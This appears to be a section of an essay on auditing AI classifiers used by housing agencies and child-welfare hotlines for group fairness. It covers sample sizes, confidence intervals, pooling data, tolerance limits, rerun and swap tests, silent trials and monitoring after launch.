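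Some combinations of characteristics are common enough to test. The AHA developers' data included 1,497 assessments of Black women. If the outcome followed a fifth of those assessments, the county could have detected a gap of about ten points between Black women and everyone else.

When the outcome is uncommon, measuring false positive rates requires assessing fewer people than measuring false negative rates. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 20 percent from one of 25 percent takes about 1,090 people without the outcome in each group, or about 1,360 people assessed per group if 80 percent don't have it. A child-welfare hotline, where false positives are the main error, can therefore measure that error more precisely than a housing agency can measure its main error, false negatives.

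Selection rates don't require outcome data, but even an extreme rate in a small group can be due to chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) works out how extreme the results must be to count as evidence for groups of different sizes. For example, if a housing tool gives a low priority to 90 percent of everyone, all the people in a group of 28 would get a low priority by chance 5.2 percent of the time, so even that result would narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

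### What a small agency can do

Most agencies will have some subgroups that are too small for a test to reliably confirm a gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same 15-point gap in simulated subgroups, and its method confirmed the gap in about 9 percent of runs with subgroups of 5 and about 95 percent with subgroups of 120. It recommends treating a subgroup as "unresolved" when the test can't confirm a gap, and publishing the raw gap, its interval, the counts and the smallest detectable effect.

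Every agency has the means to publish confidence intervals. They stop officials from mistaking a small sample for evidence that a tool has no disparity, but officials must still decide whether to use the tool.

Pooling data can settle the question more often. Ten counties that each assess 400 people a year could together run the ten-point test on one year's records, if they all tested the same model with the same instructions. If a classifier misses more women in one county and more men in another, the gaps could cancel out in the pooled figures, so each county should still publish its own. An agency can also pool records from its own past years by running old files through a new model, provided staff still write notes in much the same way.

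Merging groups is less attractive because it can hide differences between them, as the category "people of colour" did in Wilkey and colleagues' data. Hierarchical models are a compromise that estimates each group separately but pulls small groups' estimates towards the average. This makes the estimates more stable, but it can also make a real gap in a small group look smaller than it is.

Rejecting a classifier is the safest choice only if the present system is better. A county that rejects one because it can't measure the effect on veterans may be keeping a survey whose effect on veterans nobody has measured either. The decision should depend on what the classifier would do. If it would fill vacancies straight from a ranking or close referrals by itself, an inconclusive result for a group that could be badly harmed is reason enough to reject it. If it would only remind a case manager about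 missing forms, the agency could accept the uncertainty and collect more data.

### Tolerance limits and the case against one required measure

With small samples, chance partly determines whether a tool passes a fixed limit such as "no gap above five points", which officials like because it gives a yes-or-no answer. Suppose 100 people in each group had the outcome and the tool misses about half of them. If the true miss rates are equal, the measured gap will still exceed five points about 48 percent of the time. If the true gap is ten points, the tool will pass about 22 percent of the time.

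Applying the limit to the worse end of the confidence interval is better, because a small sample then makes it harder for a tool to pass. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the tool. Suppose the agency wants to rule out a ten-point disadvantage for women. With 390 women and 390 men who had the outcome, and equal true rates, a 95 percent interval would rule it out about 80 percent of the time. A tool would rarely pass for small groups, though, so the agency would need to decide in advance what to do with unresolved results.

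The limit should be based on the harm it would allow. If 400 women a year have the outcome, a miss rate five percentage points higher means 20 more women missed. Officials can judge whether 20 is acceptable more easily than they can judge a percentage or a ratio borrowed from employment law.

A regulator could require every agency to publish the same full set of figures, with the counts, and to name its leading measure before the test. This would be better than requiring a single measure from everybody. A single measure would let agencies compare vendors and would stop vendors from choosing whichever figure makes them look best, but the full set would keep most of the comparability without holding different decisions to one standard. Equal false negative rates would be the wrong target for a hotline whose main mistake is needless investigation, and equal selection rates would be wrong wherever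 need really differs. A developer can also meet a single target by making results worse for the group that was doing better, much as the new scoring in Los Angeles narrowed its gap.

### Checking the label

An audit should recalculate the error rates using at least two other outcomes. For housing, these could be returns to shelter and deaths. For child welfare, they could include hospital admissions for injuries, as in the Colorado trial. In the AHA audit, the small racial gaps among single people differed in direction between psychiatric stays and jail. If larger gaps also differed in direction, the audit's conclusion about racial disparity would depend on which outcome the auditor had chosen.

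Staff should also read a sample of files, without seeing the classifier's output, and judge whether the recorded outcome reflects the person's need or the child's danger. Software can't fully replace this review. Roy and colleagues tested an automated check for whether a gap came from data that stood in for group membership. The check was right in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong list of stand-ins, it missed all 48 cases built to contain the problem, and nothing in its output showed that it had failed.

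### Reruns, rewording and swaps

A classifier's error rates can be equal across groups while its decisions are more arbitrary for one group. If reruns change the answer for 4 percent of White clients and 8 percent of Black clients, chance determines the answer twice as often for Black clients. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel and colleagues describe this as a failure of procedural fairness that can persist when the usual group measures show no disparity.

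In their data, the share of contradictory choices hardly changed with the number of households, so an agency could estimate that share from the 435 possible pairs among 30 households. To find out whether a full ranking stays the same between runs, the agency would have to run the whole ranking at least twice.

Prompts need similar treatment, since changing the prompt also shifted the gaps between groups in Lee and colleagues' small test. None of the other variants they tried, including automatic prompt optimisation, consistently improved accuracy or fairness. An agency that tries a dozen prompts and reports the one with the smallest gap will make the classifier look fairer than it is. The agency should instead choose its prompt using one set of cases and report results from another, including results for several rewordings that staff might write.

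The format of a swap test can determine its result. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reviews four audits of so-called decision models. The audits' findings differ partly because they used different tests. In one, swapping pronouns shifted verdicts by 1 to 18 percent. Another found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios, and traced this to the model's tendency to choose the first option and its frequent use of "don't know". In a third, removing the option to abstain led to confident, stereotyped answers in place of the abstentions. An agency should therefore test a model with the exact answer options that staff will use, and test again if it later removes one, such as "refer to a supervisor".

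An agency that tests a model only on invented families may underestimate how often a swapped label changes the model's answer. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) used 3,000 invented decision scenarios and 300 based on real criminal cases. GPT-5.2 changed its answer more often on those based on real cases. However, a swapped label can contradict the rest of a real file. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on medical questions, gives the example of describing the patient as 45 years old in a case about a newborn. A person should read a sample of the swapped files and discard those that no longer make sense.

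### A silent trial against present practice

In a silent trial, the classifier runs on new cases as they arrive, but staff decide without seeing its output. Hospitals use such trials to find problems that don't show up in tests on old records. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting a kidney blockage in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial data. A new template for call notes could cause a similar failure in a hotline's classifier.

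Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review, led by the university, that found no formal guidelines for the method and wide variation in what hospitals measured. Some trials reported little about how the model performed in the clinic.

Silent trials are also usually too short to compare error rates between groups. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital that covered 1,052 admissions in six months. Allegheny County gets about 1,000 neglect referrals a month, and roughly 40 lead to a removal within three months. If half of those removals involve Black children, the county would need about 20 months to collect 390 removals in each group. An agency should measure error rates on past files and use the silent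 trial for what it can measure quickly: selection rates, unusable answers and thin files by group, and whether new records resemble the old ones.

Hiding the classifier's output from hotline staff raises an ethical problem, because the classifier may flag a child whom staff have just decided not to visit. A senior worker outside the screening team could review the most serious disagreements after staff have recorded their decisions. These reviews would alter some outcomes, so the auditor would need to mark those cases.

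The trial also allows a direct comparison with present practice, because staff and the classifier assess the same cases. For housing, the auditor can fill the same number of places from the classifier's ranking and from the current one, apply the eligibility rules to both, and compare the people each would miss. Such paired comparisons need fewer people. Suppose the current tool misses 50 percent of the women who have the outcome, the classifier misses 45 percent, and their results differ for 20 percent of those women. About 625 women with the outcome would be enough to detect the improvement, compared with about 1,560 per tool if each were tested on different women.

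### What only monitoring after launch can reveal

A silent trial hides the classifier's outputs from staff, so it can't show how they would act on them. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes between hidden outputs, which auditors can compare only with outcomes, and outputs that people use, which also produce evidence such as edits, overrides and later actions. An agency should record every override with the person's group. If supervisors overrule "investigate" more often for White families, a classifier with equal error rates could still lead to unequal investigations. Monitoring can also reveal whether workers begin to write notes with the classifier in mind.

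The agency needs a comparison group to learn whether the classifier changes what happens to people. *AI as an intervention* argues that medical AI should be judged by its effect on patients, ideally in a randomised trial. A housing agency or hotline could hide the classifier's output in a random share of cases after launch. The classifier wouldn't influence the outcomes in those cases, which would also help with a problem the ACLU raised about the AFST, that the tool influences the decisions later used to measure its accuracy.

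An agency can catch a vendor's update within days by running the same few hundred old files every week and counting the answers that change. Selection rates and overrides are usable after a few months, but error rates need a running total over a year or more. Allegheny County promised to review the AHA's fairness data at least monthly. At the rate in the audit data, each month would include about 28 Black and 25 White single people who go on to have a psychiatric stay, so the county could reliably detect only a gap of about 38 percentage points or more from a single month's figures.

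Automatic alarms have this limit too. When Roy and colleagues tested one that tracks error gaps over time, its false alarms and missed changes depended mostly on which simulated group of patients they used, so a setting that worked for one group failed for another. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI after launch, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models, so agencies will find few working examples to copy. An agency would have to set its alarms from its own records and decide before launch which result would make it switch the classifier off.
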